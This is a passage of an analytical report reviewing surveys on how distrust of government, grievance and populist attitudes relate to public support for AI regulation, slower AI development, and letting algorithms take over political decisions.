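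| Trust in the European Parliament | 0–10 | +0.095 | +1.0 |
| Sharing the Spanish government's values | 0–10 | −0.046 (not significant) | −0.5 |
| Sharing the EU's values | 0–10 | +0.148 | +1.5 |
| Believing politicians are competent | 1–7 | −0.133 (borderline) | −0.8 |

Trust in the national parliament made no visible difference to support for regulation, while people who trusted the European Parliament were more supportive. Miranda Olivares and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Spaniards look to the EU for regulation, whose AI Act is the main set of AI rules in Europe. If so, a version of Hetherington's theory could still hold, in which people need to trust only the institution that writes the rules.

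The comparison between the two parliaments is weak because their coefficients differ by only 0.10, which could easily be chance when each has a standard error of 0.045. The contrast between sharing the EU's values and sharing the Spanish government's is larger and more convincing. But people may feel close to the EU because they like its rules, rather than like its rules because they feel close to it. The regression also did not include a measure of trust in companies, the most important attitude in Aghion and colleagues' theory.

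Between late 2018 and mid-2019, several years before ChatGPT, 47,951 adults in a long-running New Zealand panel study rated their support, from 1 to 7, for a tougher proposal, "strict regulation limiting the development and use" of AI. Unlike the Spanish question, this one comes close to measuring support for restraint.

The New Zealand analysis used personality and demographics as predictors but not trust in government or companies, so it can't be compared with the Spanish results on trust. Its most relevant predictor is neighbourhood deprivation, with a standardised coefficient of +0.059. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 52% of people in the more deprived half would be more supportive than average, against 48% in the other half. People in poor areas may have less reason to trust the government, in which case the result is slight evidence that distrust adds to demand for regulation.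 But they may also have more to fear from automation. All the predictors together explained only about 5% of the variance.

Neither study settles which theory is right. The 2023 American survey by Bullock and colleagues remains the better test because it measured trust in both government and companies, and its results partly supported both theories. People who distrusted companies were more likely to want AI development slowed. With the other attitudes held fixed, people who trusted government were also slightly more likely to want a slowdown.

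### Incompetent, captured or overbearing

People can distrust the government because they think it is incompetent, serves the industries it regulates, or interferes too much. All three groups would give the same low answer if asked how much they trust Congress, but their reasons have different implications for AI policy.

People who believe the government is overbearing have a direct reason to oppose AI rules, since any new rule adds to the problem they see. Some evidence for this comes from Spain, where the strongest predictor of support for AI regulation was a preference for state intervention over free markets, measured by support for rent controls, climate laws and a state guarantee of a livelihood. Whether people placed themselves on the left or the right made no significant difference after controlling for that preference. The link is probably exaggerated, because the AI question had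 the same format as the other three and also described a government action, so anyone who tends to approve of such proposals would support all four.

The effect of perceived incompetence is harder to predict. Someone who expects officials to botch the job might prefer no rules, or might want simple ones that are hard to botch, such as a ban. Miranda Olivares and colleagues cite earlier research by König, Wurster and Siewert (2023) in which people who saw policymakers as less competent were more willing to leave AI to the market. But Miranda Olivares and colleagues themselves found that Spaniards who considered politicians incompetent were slightly more in favour of regulation. Support was also higher among people who preferred decisions by experts to decisions by the government. Perhaps many people who think little of politicians imagine someone else writing the rules. In the American data,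 by contrast, people who believed governments had the power to regulate AI were more willing to ask for a slowdown, which suggests that doubts about ability reduce support.

The belief that industries capture their regulators has a history on the left that predates its current popularity with accelerationist writers. In *How the Left and Right Undermined Trust in Government* (2021), a podcast from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the historian Paul Sabin describes how Ralph Nader and other liberal reformers of the 1970s attacked government agencies for helping the industries they regulated. Amy Fried, the other guest, describes how conservatives from Barry Goldwater to Donald Trump undermined government to move policy to the right. Both campaigns encouraged distrust, but Nader wanted stricter safety rules. A person who shares his suspicions might oppose a licensing scheme designed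 with the help of large AI companies but support a strict limit that leaves officials no discretion.

None of the AI surveys discussed so far includes a question on whether regulators would serve the AI companies. Researchers have separated the reasons for distrust in studies of other subjects. *Political Trust and Redistribution*, the registration of a June 2024 experiment at Tokyo University of Science, describes giving some respondents information to increase their trust, either about whether politicians collude with business elites or about whether governments waste money. The same design would work for AI, with a question about a licensing agency replacing the one about redistribution.

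Until someone runs it, a trust coefficient near zero is hard to interpret. Suppose half of the people who distrust the Spanish Congress think it is too close to business and want stricter rules, while the other half think it interferes too much and want none. Their opinions would cancel out, and trust in Congress would appear not to matter, as it did in the survey. Czeglédi's mix of positive and negative coefficients is what one would expect if the most common reasons for distrust varied by country. But trust in Congress may simply be irrelevant to what Spaniards think about AI, and the published results fit that explanation equally well.

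### What happens when regulation has a cost

Respondents give up nothing by telling an interviewer that the government should regulate AI more. This is a serious problem for testing Hetherington's theory, which holds that trust matters when a policy demands a sacrifice. If a question mentions no sacrifice, distrustful people can agree with it as readily as anyone else. Evidence that they do agree therefore supports Aghion and colleagues less than it first appears to.

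The wording of the Annenberg question makes this worse. Saying that the government "has done too little" criticizes the government, and people who think badly of it may agree partly for that reason. The statement is also easy to agree with, since someone who wants only a few modest rules can say "too little" if almost none exist.

Support for regulation clearly extends to people who like or use AI, even though they have more to lose from new rules. Among the small group who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive, 43% still told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little. In the summer wave, 63% of heavy users of AI said the same, compared with 71% of people who had not used it in the past month, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the question didn't mention any loss to users, and many heavy users may have been thinking of rules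 that would affect only the companies.

People agree less when asked who should be in charge of regulating AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring wave, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% wanted the states to, while 33% were unsure or gave no answer. Only 1% gave no answer when asked whether the government had done enough. Some of the 33% may not know how the two levels of government divide their work. Others may trust neither level, as 39% of Americans trust neither party to handle AI, but "neither" was not an option.

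Opponents of regulation mention competition with China more than any other trade-off, and it seems to reduce support. In the March poll by Napolitan News Service that mentioned China, voters who saw limited regulation as the bigger risk outnumbered those who chose strict rules by only 10 percentage points. In the Annenberg survey that month, respondents who answered "too little" outnumbered those who answered "too much" by 57 points. The samples and questions differ too much to attribute the whole gap to China, but the comparison suggests that much of the support is conditional. The Annenberg survey's question on China can't test this because it is about AI's impact on American competition with China and doesn't mention rules.

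A better test would be to tell respondents which agency would enforce the rules and what the rules would require them to give up, then compare the answers of people who trust that agency with those of people who don't. Hetherington's theory predicts that the gap between the two groups will widen as the sacrifice grows. Aghion and colleagues' model predicts that distrustful people will keep supporting the rules as long as they expect the companies to do more damage than the agency.

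The Annenberg survey question closest to a concrete decision was about building new data centres in the respondent's area. Opposition rose from 49% to 61% between the two waves, while the share saying there was "too little" regulation barely changed. People who distrust the government for any reason can still try to restrain AI by opposing a data centre, because doing so doesn't require confidence that Washington can write good rules for AI. But many opponents may be thinking only of their electricity bills, and the surveys did not include a question about their reasons.

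## Grievance and anti-elite attitudes

Edelman's 2025 survey, unlike those discussed so far, measured both political grievance and attitudes to AI. The people who felt most wronged were much less likely than others to trust AI.

### Edelman's grievance scale

The UK edition of Edelman's *Trust and the Crisis of Grievance* (2025) measures grievance with six questions. Respondents used sliders to show whether they thought government serves everyone or only certain groups, and whether its actions are improving or hurting their quality of life. They answered the same two questions about business. They also rated how true it was that elites are getting richer than they deserve while regular people struggle to pay their bills, and that the system favours the rich and powerful. Edelman classed people with up to two of these six complaints as having low grievance, those with three or four as moderate,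 and those with five or six as high.

Since people in the high group can lack only one complaint, they all have at least one about government and one about business. Someone who blames the government and the rich but approves of business scores four at most. That person resembles those who distrust government but trust AI companies, the people who seemed most likely to support acceleration in the 2023 American survey. Edelman's scale puts them in the moderate group or lower, along with people who have quite different complaints, so the results can't show whether the two kinds of people feel differently about AI.

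Grievance overlaps heavily with distrust, but many of the most distrustful people do not have high grievance. Edelman also sorted respondents by their average trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations. Among the least trusting 1% of respondents, 55% had high grievance, compared with 8% of the most trusting group.

Edelman surveyed just over 33,000 people online in 28 countries between 25 October and 16 November 2024, with about 1,150 respondents in most countries. In China and Thailand, it did not ask the questions about government, so neither country has a grievance score.

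The survey's press release, Edelman's *Violence and Spread of Disinformation Now Seen as Legitimate Tools for Change* (2025), states that the firm helps clients "evolve, promote and protect their brands and reputations". Because Edelman sells advice on winning trust, it has a commercial reason to present distrust as a crisis and to find a new crisis regularly. A year later, Edelman (2026) announced that grievance had "devolved into insularity", meaning a reluctance to trust people who are different. That incentive is a reason to be wary of the headlines, but there is less reason to doubt the percentages, since Edelman publishes its questions and cut-offs.

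### Trust in AI among people with a grievance

The table below shows the percentage of people in each group who trust AI, who are comfortable with businesses using it, and who trust several institutions. The 26-country averages come from the technology-sector edition of Edelman's *Trust and the Crisis of Grievance* (2025).

| | Low grievance | Moderate grievance | High grievance |
|---|---|---|---|
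| UK: trust AI | 47% | 24% | 14% |
| UK: comfortable with business using AI | 41% | 26% | 15% |
| UK: trust business | 66% | 53% | 32% |
| UK: trust chief executives in general | 52% | 36% | 15% |
| UK: trust government | 55% | 36% | 18% |
| 26 countries: trust AI | 56% | 46% | 34% |
| 26 countries: comfortable with business using AI | 50% | 42% | 29% |

The UK differences are too large to be due to chance. Only half of the 1,151 British respondents answered the AI questions, which leaves about 150 people in the high-grievance group, but the 33-point gap in trust in AI has a margin of error of about 9 points.

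Among Britons, grievance seems to be linked to lower trust in general, including trust in AI. Trust in AI is about 70% lower in the high-grievance group than in the low-grievance group, and trust in government and in chief executives is lower by almost the same proportion. The gap in trust in business is somewhat smaller. This pattern would fit if people who feel wronged see AI as one more thing that powerful people are doing to them. But some respondents may give low ratings to everything, which would produce both a high grievance score and low trust in AI.

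Income and age could also explain part of the gap, because the published figures don't adjust for either. Across the 28 countries, 44% of people in the lowest income group trusted AI, compared with 55% in the highest. So even if everyone with high grievance were poor and everyone with low grievance were rich, income would account for only about half of the 22-point gap in the 26-country average. Age could account for more, since 57% of people under 35 trusted AI, compared with 38% of those aged 55 and over.

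The results also show that few aggrieved people could be AI enthusiasts. People with high grievance make up 26% of British adults, and 14% of that group trust AI, so aggrieved people who trust AI are about 4% of the population. People with low grievance make up 30% of adults but about half of those who trust AI.

Neither of Edelman's AI questions was about the pace of development. In the 2023 American survey by Bullock and colleagues, people who trusted AI less were more in favour of slowing its development. The high-grievance group therefore probably leans towards restraint, although this inference combines two different surveys.

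Another of Edelman's questions better shows what aggrieved people want done. Edelman asked whether business was doing enough to retrain people whose jobs automation and AI are eliminating or changing. In the UK, 59% of people with high grievance thought it should do more, compared with 32% of those with low grievance. Like the Americans who distrust their government but want it to regulate AI, people with high grievance want more from business even though most of them don't trust it.

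### Being left behind and having no choice

A year later, in October 2025, Edelman polled about 1,000 people in each of five countries specifically on AI (*Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads*, 2025). Respondents chose which of two futures was more likely. The table shows the percentage who expected that "people like me" would be left behind by generative AI rather than gain any real advantage from it. Low income means the bottom quarter of households in that country, and high income the top quarter.

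| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 71% | 60% | 38% |
| United States | 65% | 50% | 47% |
| Germany | 59% | 50% | 40% |
| China | 36% | 25% | 21% |
| Brazil | 33% | 35% | 22% |

Poorer people were more pessimistic in every country except Brazil, where the low- and middle-income groups gave almost the same answer. Income doesn't fully explain the pessimism, since nearly half of the richest Americans expected to be left behind, a higher proportion than among the poorest Chinese respondents. The format may exaggerate the pessimism, because people had to pick a side even if they expected AI to make little difference to them.

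In all three Western countries, people who distrusted AI were more likely to feel that it was being forced on them. In the UK, 71% of those who distrusted AI felt this way, compared with 45% of those who trusted it. The figures were 67% and 48% in the United States, and 57% and 44% in Germany. Many people seem to be right that AI is being forced on them. In a June 2026 King's College London survey of 2,055 British adults, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to.

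Feeling forced to use AI is a plausible source of grievance, but it doesn't necessarily lead people to support restraint. Some would be satisfied by a right to speak to a human at the bank, which wouldn't slow AI development. Others don't seem to mind feeling forced. Among Chinese respondents who trusted AI, 85% agreed that it was being forced on them, the highest figure for any group in the poll.

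### How researchers measure populist attitudes

Edelman's scale covers complaints about business, government and the rich, but political scientists who study populism usually measure something narrower. Akkerman, Mudde and Zaslove asked Dutch voters how strongly they agreed with each of a list of statements. One was that the people, not politicians, should make the most important policy decisions. Others were that respondents would rather have an ordinary citizen represent them than a specialised politician, and that what people call compromise in politics is really selling out. A person's populism score is the average of their answers.

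The researchers also measured two rival outlooks, pluralism and elitism. Pluralists value compromise and want politicians to listen to many different groups. Elitists think politicians should lead rather than follow, or that the country would be better off if experts or successful business people made the important decisions.

The elite in this populism scale consists mainly of politicians, and none of the statements is about companies. Someone can therefore score high on populism while admiring the people who run AI companies, and may see a billionaire who insults politicians as an ally. Such a person would have fewer of Edelman's six complaints, so the two measures could easily relate differently to opinions about AI. Whether populists would like AI to take over some of the politicians' decisions is a separate question.

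Populists can also see scientists as the elite. *Science-related populism* (Mede and Schäfer, 2020) describes a belief that ordinary people are in conflict with an academic elite that ignores their common sense. People who hold this belief want the public to decide what scientists study, and they trust everyday experience over research. To measure it, Mede, Schäfer and Tobias Füchslin developed eight statements covering four views: that ordinary people are good, that scientists are self-interested, that the public should influence research, and that common sense is a better guide than science. A person's overall score is the lowest of their four scores, so someone who only dislikes scientists doesn't count as a science-related populist.

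Distrust of scientists could increase support for slower AI development in some people and reduce it in others. Scientists build AI, which gives people who distrust them a reason to be suspicious of it. But scientists also issue many of the best-known warnings about AI, and people who think experts exaggerate to get attention or funding may dismiss those warnings.

In the October 2025 poll, 60% of Britons and 53% of Americans trusted "scientists or AI researchers" to tell the truth about generative AI. Only about 30% in either country trusted chief executives or government leaders to do so. In both countries, 68% trusted "someone like me", somewhat more than trusted the experts. A year earlier, 76% of Britons had trusted scientists to do what is right. Adding AI researchers to the description may have lowered the figure, but the question's subject and wording also changed.

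### What supporters of populist parties think

Party support is a rough proxy for populist attitudes, because people vote for populist parties for many reasons, including immigration. Its advantage is that many surveys record it.

Mansell, Beyer and colleagues, in *Political Preferences and Support for Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a voluntary survey of about 5,400 Toronto residents, conducted after the city's 2023 mayoral election. Respondents said whether they supported the use of AI in general, and whether its use should be encouraged or restricted. Although 61% supported the use of AI, more respondents wanted it restricted (47%) than encouraged (38%).

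The table shows the average answer among each party's voters in the 2021 federal election, in standard deviations above or below the sample average. The figures are adjusted for age, education, income, gender, familiarity with AI and several other characteristics.

| Party | Voters in sample | Support for using AI | Wish to encourage AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Democratic Party (left) | 1,525 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
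| Liberal Party (centre-left) | 2,804 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Conservative Party (right) | 536 | −0.03 | +0.15 |
| People's Party (populist right) | 76 | −0.48 | −0.21 (not significant) |

People's Party voters were the least supportive of AI by a wide margin. Being on the right doesn't explain this, because across the whole sample, people who placed themselves further to the right were slightly more supportive than those on the left. Mansell and colleagues also describe the New Democratic Party as populist, and conclude that support for AI is lower on both the populist left and the populist right. Most accounts, however, describe the party as social democratic, and its voters' support for AI was barely below average.

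The second question is closer to the choice between acceleration and restraint, although it is about the use of AI rather than its development. The People's Party result on that question is unclear, because its voters could be anywhere from 0.44 standard deviations below average to just above it. The party combines right-wing populism with libertarian policies, so some of its supporters may dislike AI and still not want the government to restrict it. This explanation is little more than a guess, because the sample included only 76 of the party's voters, all volunteers from Toronto.

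More in Common's *Britons' attitudes towards technology* found that supporters of Reform UK, the right-wing populist party led by Nigel Farage, trusted every institution less than other voters did when it came to introducing new technology. The gap was especially large for universities, the European Union and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. Most Britons thought technology was changing too fast, a view particularly common among Reform and Conservative voters.

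More in Common also divides the public into seven groups by values, and two of the groups that favour Reform differ on technology. The "Dissenting Disruptors", who are 20% of the population and the core of Reform's support, distrust government, public services and private companies. They lean towards preventing harm even if that slows technological progress. The "Traditional Conservatives", who are 8% of the population, also favour Reform over any other party. Of the seven groups, they are the most inclined to trust large companies rather than the government with new technology, and they generally expect it to help business and the economy. This fits the American findings on trust in companies well, though it concerns technology in general and not only AI.

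*UK Compass* reports on a December 2025 survey of 2,911 British adults by the research organisations Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights. The report includes advice for people campaigning for stronger AI rules. In the survey, 65% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast and 2% too slowly. When asked who would mainly benefit from AI, 68% chose the wealthiest households and corporations.

The researchers sorted respondents into six groups based on their answers about AI, including how fast it was moving and who would gain from it. One group, the "Alarmed Populists", makes up 19.5% of adults. Of these people, 97% are concerned about AI, 89% say it is moving too fast, and only 3% trust the government to control it. These figures are not strong evidence that populists want AI slowed, because the sorting itself put alarmed, distrustful people in this group. The researchers did not use a populism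 scale, so it is unknown whether the group's members are populists in Akkerman, Mudde and Zaslove's sense.

Votes are a more independent test, and the Alarmed Populists split almost evenly between the Greens (28%) and Reform (25%). Reform did better among the Disengaged Traditionalists, 40% of whom intended to vote for the party. This group is also larger, so it provides roughly twice as many Reform voters. Most of its members (83%) are concerned about AI, but only 31% have ever used it and 67% are aged 55 or over. Their concern may come more from age and unfamiliarity with AI than from dislike of elites.

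*UK Compass* argues that distrust of government acts as a "switch", with people who are anxious about AI moving to Reform if they think the state can't act and to the Greens if they think it can. The evidence for this is weak. If it were true, the Alarmed Populists, the most distrustful group, should strongly favour Reform, but they don't. The regional figures also give it little support. Of the four regions presented as evidence, London has the least distrust and the smallest rise in support for Reform, but among the other three, support rose most in Scotland, the least distrustful of them.

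Reform voters are also less hostile to the rich than many other voters. When asked to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth, 55% of Reform voters chose to rein in billionaires, compared with 63.5% of all respondents and 90% of Green voters. 44% of Reform voters approved of Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, compared with 3% of Green voters. People who resent elites but mainly have politicians in mind may not resent the people building AI.

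The October 2025 poll included Germany, but Edelman published political breakdowns only for the left, centre and right. These breakdowns therefore can't show whether supporters of Alternative for Germany (AfD), the country's main radical-right party, resemble Reform's.

### Automation as a source of grievance

Grievance may affect how people see AI, but AI may also cause grievance. Someone who loses a job to a machine has good reason to say that business is hurting their quality of life and that the rich are gaining at the expense of people who struggle to pay their bills.

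*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. To measure each voter's vulnerability, it estimated which jobs a person with the same background would probably have held before robots became common, then combined that with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. It didn't rely on voters' current jobs because robots might already have pushed some of them into other work.

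People more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers controlled for other explanations such as hostility to immigrants and the effects of globalisation. An individual voter's anger can't have caused factories across a country to buy robots, so this is better evidence about the direction of causation than a survey that measures grievance and views on AI at the same time.

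Other research is less clear about which parties benefit. Mansell and colleagues cite European studies in which workers who felt vulnerable to automation were more likely to support left-leaning parties, while greater use of digital technology by businesses was associated with support for right-wing populism. They also cite an American study that linked factory robots to support for Donald Trump in 2016. They attribute the Canadian results to populist voters' greater worry about losing jobs to automation, but their data can't test this explanation.

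Industrial robots mostly replaced factory workers, while generative AI can do much office work, so the people AI harms may already have different politics. Fear of losing work may also affect people's views before any job disappears. In the October 2025 poll, 21% of employees who thought AI was making their jobs less secure welcomed its growing use, compared with 50% of those who thought it was making their jobs more secure.

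AI is unlikely to have caused most of the grievance that Edelman measured in late 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. American trust in government had already been falling for decades. NatCen, a British social research institute, connects Reform's rise to long waits for health treatment and a Labour government that has struggled to deliver the change it promised. *UK Compass* found that voters who had left Labour were more worried about AI than those who had stayed. But only a low single-digit percentage of respondents chose AI when asked which issues mattered most to them.

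If grievance makes people suspicious of AI, a government that regained their trust would probably make them more willing to accept rapid development. If AI is causing the grievance, better government in other areas would do less to change their minds, and support for restraint would grow as more people lost work. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by interviewing the same people before and after AI reached their workplaces.

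### High-trust countries and trusting people

China seems to offer simple evidence that trust in institutions makes people keen on AI. On Edelman's index of trust in four types of institution, China scored 77 out of 100 in late 2024 and the United States scored 47. In the same survey, 72% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans.

But a pattern across countries may not hold among the people within them. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. The table below gives an invented example with the same overall levels of trust in AI.

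| | Share who trust government | Trust in AI among those who trust government | Trust in AI among those who distrust government | Trust in AI overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 70% | 80% | 72% |
| Country B | 20% | 24% | 34% | 32% |

Country A has more trust in government than the other country, and far more trust in AI. Within each country, however, enthusiasm for AI is 10 percentage points higher among people who distrust government than among those who trust it. Something other than trust in government makes both groups in Country A more positive about AI.

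Economic growth could be that something else. In *Innovation Backlash*, Richard Edelman, the firm's chief executive, attributes the higher trust in developing countries partly to people's belief that their governments have delivered growth and prosperity. People whose lives have improved quickly may credit the government and also expect new technology to continue the improvement. Brazil's results suggest that this optimism matters more than the trust. The country scored 51 on the trust index, only slightly above the United States, but 67% of Brazilians trusted AI in October 2025, compared with 32% of Americans.

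Survey methods may also exaggerate the differences between countries. Edelman interviews people online, and it warns that in countries where fewer people use the internet, its samples are younger, more urban and richer than the population. Younger and richer people are more likely to trust AI. In an authoritarian country, some respondents may give favourable answers to any question that seems political. Others may tend to agree with any survey statement, which could be why so many Chinese respondents both trusted AI and agreed that it was being forced on them.

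The same problem may affect Edelman's 26-country figures on grievance. If the firm pooled respondents from all the countries, the low-grievance group would contain more people from optimistic countries, and part of the 22-point gap in trust in AI would be a difference between countries. The British figures avoid this because they compare Britons with one another. Such a comparison would be difficult in China even if Edelman asked the questions about government there, because fewer than 100 of about 1,000 Chinese respondents in the October poll distrusted AI.

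## Distrust of politicians and the wish to let machines decide

People who distrust politicians have an obvious reason to welcome AI, since it might take over some of the politicians' work. A computer program has no use for a bribe and no friends to favour, so it may seem a fairer judge than a minister to someone who thinks most officials are corrupt or biased. This is probably the most likely way for distrust to turn into support for AI.

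Distrust of officials leads a person to support faster AI development only if they hold several other beliefs. They must think that officials decide badly because of their motives, not because the problems are hard. They must also think that a machine would lack those motives and that nobody else with bad motives would control it. Finally, they must think that a suitable machine doesn't exist yet or is taking too long to arrive.

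The belief about control is the hardest to defend. A government that used AI to make decisions would choose the system, buy it from a company, set its goals and decide when to overrule it. Anyone who distrusts the government therefore has a reason to distrust the AI it uses. People who distrust both government and AI companies, the more common combination in the 2023 American survey, also have a reason to distrust the company that supplies it.

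### Seats in parliament for an algorithm

The best-known evidence that people would accept replacing some politicians with an algorithm comes from IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021*. In January 2021 the university surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, the United States and China. It asked them how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm with access to their data "to maximise your interests". Among Europeans, 51% were in favour (16% strongly and 35% somewhat). Support was 75% in China, 66% in Spain, 59% in Italy, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. If the samples were of equal size, each country had about 250 respondents and a margin of error of about 6 points.

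Oscar Jonsson, the academic director of the centre that ran the survey, connected the result to a "decades long decline of belief in democracy", according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). The answers to another survey question fit that explanation. Europeans and Americans both put ending corruption first when asked what would most improve their belief in democracy. But IE University didn't report whether the people most worried about corruption were also the ones who wanted an algorithm in parliament.

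The question is a poor measure of trust in machines because it also proposes having fewer politicians. König (2023) pointed out in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* that people may have agreed because they wanted a smaller parliament. Other answers in the same survey support his suspicion. Only 30% of Europeans preferred AI to a human for deciding on their own welfare payments, and 33% for approving a work visa. People who don't trust an algorithm with a visa are unlikely to trust it with the law, so many respondents probably agreed mainly because they liked the idea of removing politicians.

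The wording also presupposes that the problem of control is solved, since it describes an algorithm that works for the respondent. There was no "don't know" option, so people who had never thought about the idea had to pick a side.

An earlier version of the survey used a simpler question, and support was much lower. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports that in 2019, a quarter of respondents in eight European countries would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. Support seems unlikely to have doubled in two years, so the new wording probably explains much of the difference.

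Voters in at least one city have had the chance to act on this preference. A candidate promising an "AI mayor" has stood in Tama, a Tokyo suburb of about 150,000 people. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that support fell in later elections, to 516 votes in 2022. The idea has been more popular in surveys than it was in Tama's elections, though one small city is weak evidence.

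### Chatbots and elected representatives

More recent evidence comes from Global Dialogues, a series of online discussions and surveys run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public participation in decisions about technology. Each round has about 1,000 participants from around 70 countries. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports as its headline finding that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

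If that figure comes from the two separate ratings described in Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, it is the share of people who trust chatbots, not the share who trust them more than elected officials. In one round with 1,052 participants, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials. The share who trusted chatbots but not officials could be anywhere from 30% to 58%, depending on how many trusted both.

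The number was lower when participants compared AI directly with their government representatives. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, 38% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf. That figure pools 3,076 responses from three rounds between March and August 2025. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* adds that agreement rose slightly from round to round.

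Even 38% is a lot of people, but the participants are probably not typical of the world's population. Two-thirds of them used AI for emotional support at least once a month. By contrast, a December 2025 YouGov survey found that 37% of British adults never used AI and only 18% trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions.

In the 2025 index, 55% of the same participants trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted AI companies. So a good number of people trust a product to act in their interests while distrusting the firm that makes it. They may be judging from experience, since a chatbot has answered their questions politely hundreds of times and most have probably never spoken to their political representative. That is an understandable reason to like a chatbot, but its maker can still change how it behaves.

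### Whether distrustful people are keener on machines

These surveys show how many people would let a machine make political decisions, but not whether distrust of politicians is the reason. Studies that compare trusting and distrustful respondents find little evidence that it is.

König surveyed 1,115 Germans aged 18 to 74 from an online panel. They rated six uses of AI on a five-point scale, ranging from routine paperwork to making decisions in place of politicians and standing for election. Only routine paperwork had an average rating above the midpoint. About 10% of respondents averaged 3 or more across the two most drastic uses.

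Support for replacing politicians with computers was lower among people with a populist view of democracy. König measured that view as the belief that politics should carry out the people's single true will as directly as possible. He deliberately left out hostility to elites, which researchers usually count as part of populist attitudes, so the finding is not strong evidence against the idea that resentment of elites makes people want machines to replace politicians.

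König measured political discontent separately, however, with questions on satisfaction with democracy, alienation from politicians and trust in five institutions. When he included all three measures in one regression, only dissatisfaction with democracy was associated with more support for replacing politicians, and only weakly. Low trust in institutions had a similarly weak association when he entered it without the other two. He concluded that support for AI in politics does not seem to express discontent. It may be fairer to say that discontent adds a little support for the most extreme proposal and none for the milder ones.

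Some of the people who were keener on replacing politicians with AI thought politics should give the majority whatever it wants at the time. Others were content to let professional politicians govern without bothering the public. Neither group sounds especially angry. Both care more about results than about how politicians reach decisions, so it may not matter much to them whether a person or a machine is in charge. People who wanted experts to govern were no keener on AI than anyone else, perhaps because they had human experts in mind.

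Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, tested the same idea in November 2024 by asking 990 British and 2,117 Japanese respondents to rate their support for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" from 1 to 5. Nearly four in five Britons chose 1, "do not support at all". The British average was 1.40, so at most about 13% can have chosen 4 or 5, far below the 31% of Britons who favoured giving seats to an algorithm in 2021. The surveys were nearly four years apart, but they also differed in wording, as the newer question did not mention cutting the number of politicians or having the machine serve the respondent.

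Britons who distrusted the government were no more likely than others to want AI to take politicians' decisions. In Japan, support for this rose with trust in the government, and was about 0.3 of a point higher at the top of a seven-point trust scale than at the bottom. In both countries, people who trusted the government more were also keener on AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions. One would expect the opposite if people mainly wanted AI to replace politicians they distrust.

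Results from a larger set of countries are similar. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed people in 25 countries and found that those more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. Enthusiasts may simply worry less about regulation, but they don't seem to have given up on government.

Comparisons between countries can give the opposite impression. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) combined a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with a 0-to-10 index of democracy. People in less democratic countries were more accepting of AI and saw AI systems as more trustworthy. With income, education, knowledge of AI and other national characteristics held fixed, a country five points lower on the index scored about 0.2 to 0.3 of a point higher on these measures.

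The study compares national averages, and a low democracy score doesn't mean that citizens distrust their government, so the results don't show that people with bad governments want honest machines instead. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a study of eight European countries in which people in the flawed democracies trusted government more than people in the full democracies did, and also had a more positive attitude to AI. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest three explanations, in all of which people accept AI because they accept power in general: they get used to decisions nobody explains, defer to authority, or come to justify the system they live under.

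### Slow officials and biased officials

Surveys usually don't describe the human official that AI would replace, so respondents have to imagine one. Some may picture an ideal representative who listens and can explain a decision, while others may picture the politicians they have. An experiment can include a description of the official.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had 1,198 British adults each read three short descriptions, one each about tax returns, welfare claims and bail. In some, human officials did the work, with delays, mistakes and inconsistent decisions. In others, an AI system did it quickly and consistently. A third kind described the same successful AI system but added a serious problem. After each description, respondents rated their trust in government and their sense that people like them had lost control, and said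 whether the state should use more AI, less or about the same.

| What respondents read | Trust in government (1–7) | Sense of lost control (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it faster and more consistently | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI does it, but the state can no longer manage without AI | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI does it, but its decisions are hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
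| AI does it, but nobody knows how it decides | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Respondents wanted less AI in government in 49% of the 3,594 answers and more in 19%. These totals exaggerate the opposition, because nearly three-fifths of the answers followed a description of a serious problem. Respondents wanted less AI in between 66% and 71% of those answers and, judging by the published figures, in only about a fifth of the rest.

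After reading about human officials, 45% of respondents wanted the state to use more AI, compared with 23% after reading about a working AI system. The 45% figure is the best evidence here that unfavourable descriptions of officials create demand for machines, but the description of officials included hardly any AI, so wanting more was not asking for much.

Demand for AI seems to have more to do with slowness than with bias. Wuttke and colleagues' regression results imply that about 55% wanted more AI after reading about human welfare officials and about 45% after reading about human tax officials, but only about 32% after reading about judges deciding on bail. Only the bail description focused on biased judges and unequal treatment, so it should have produced the most demand if people mainly wanted machines because humans are unfair. However, a bail decision can put someone in jail, and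 people may want a human to take responsibility for that even if judges are biased. None of the descriptions mentioned corruption.

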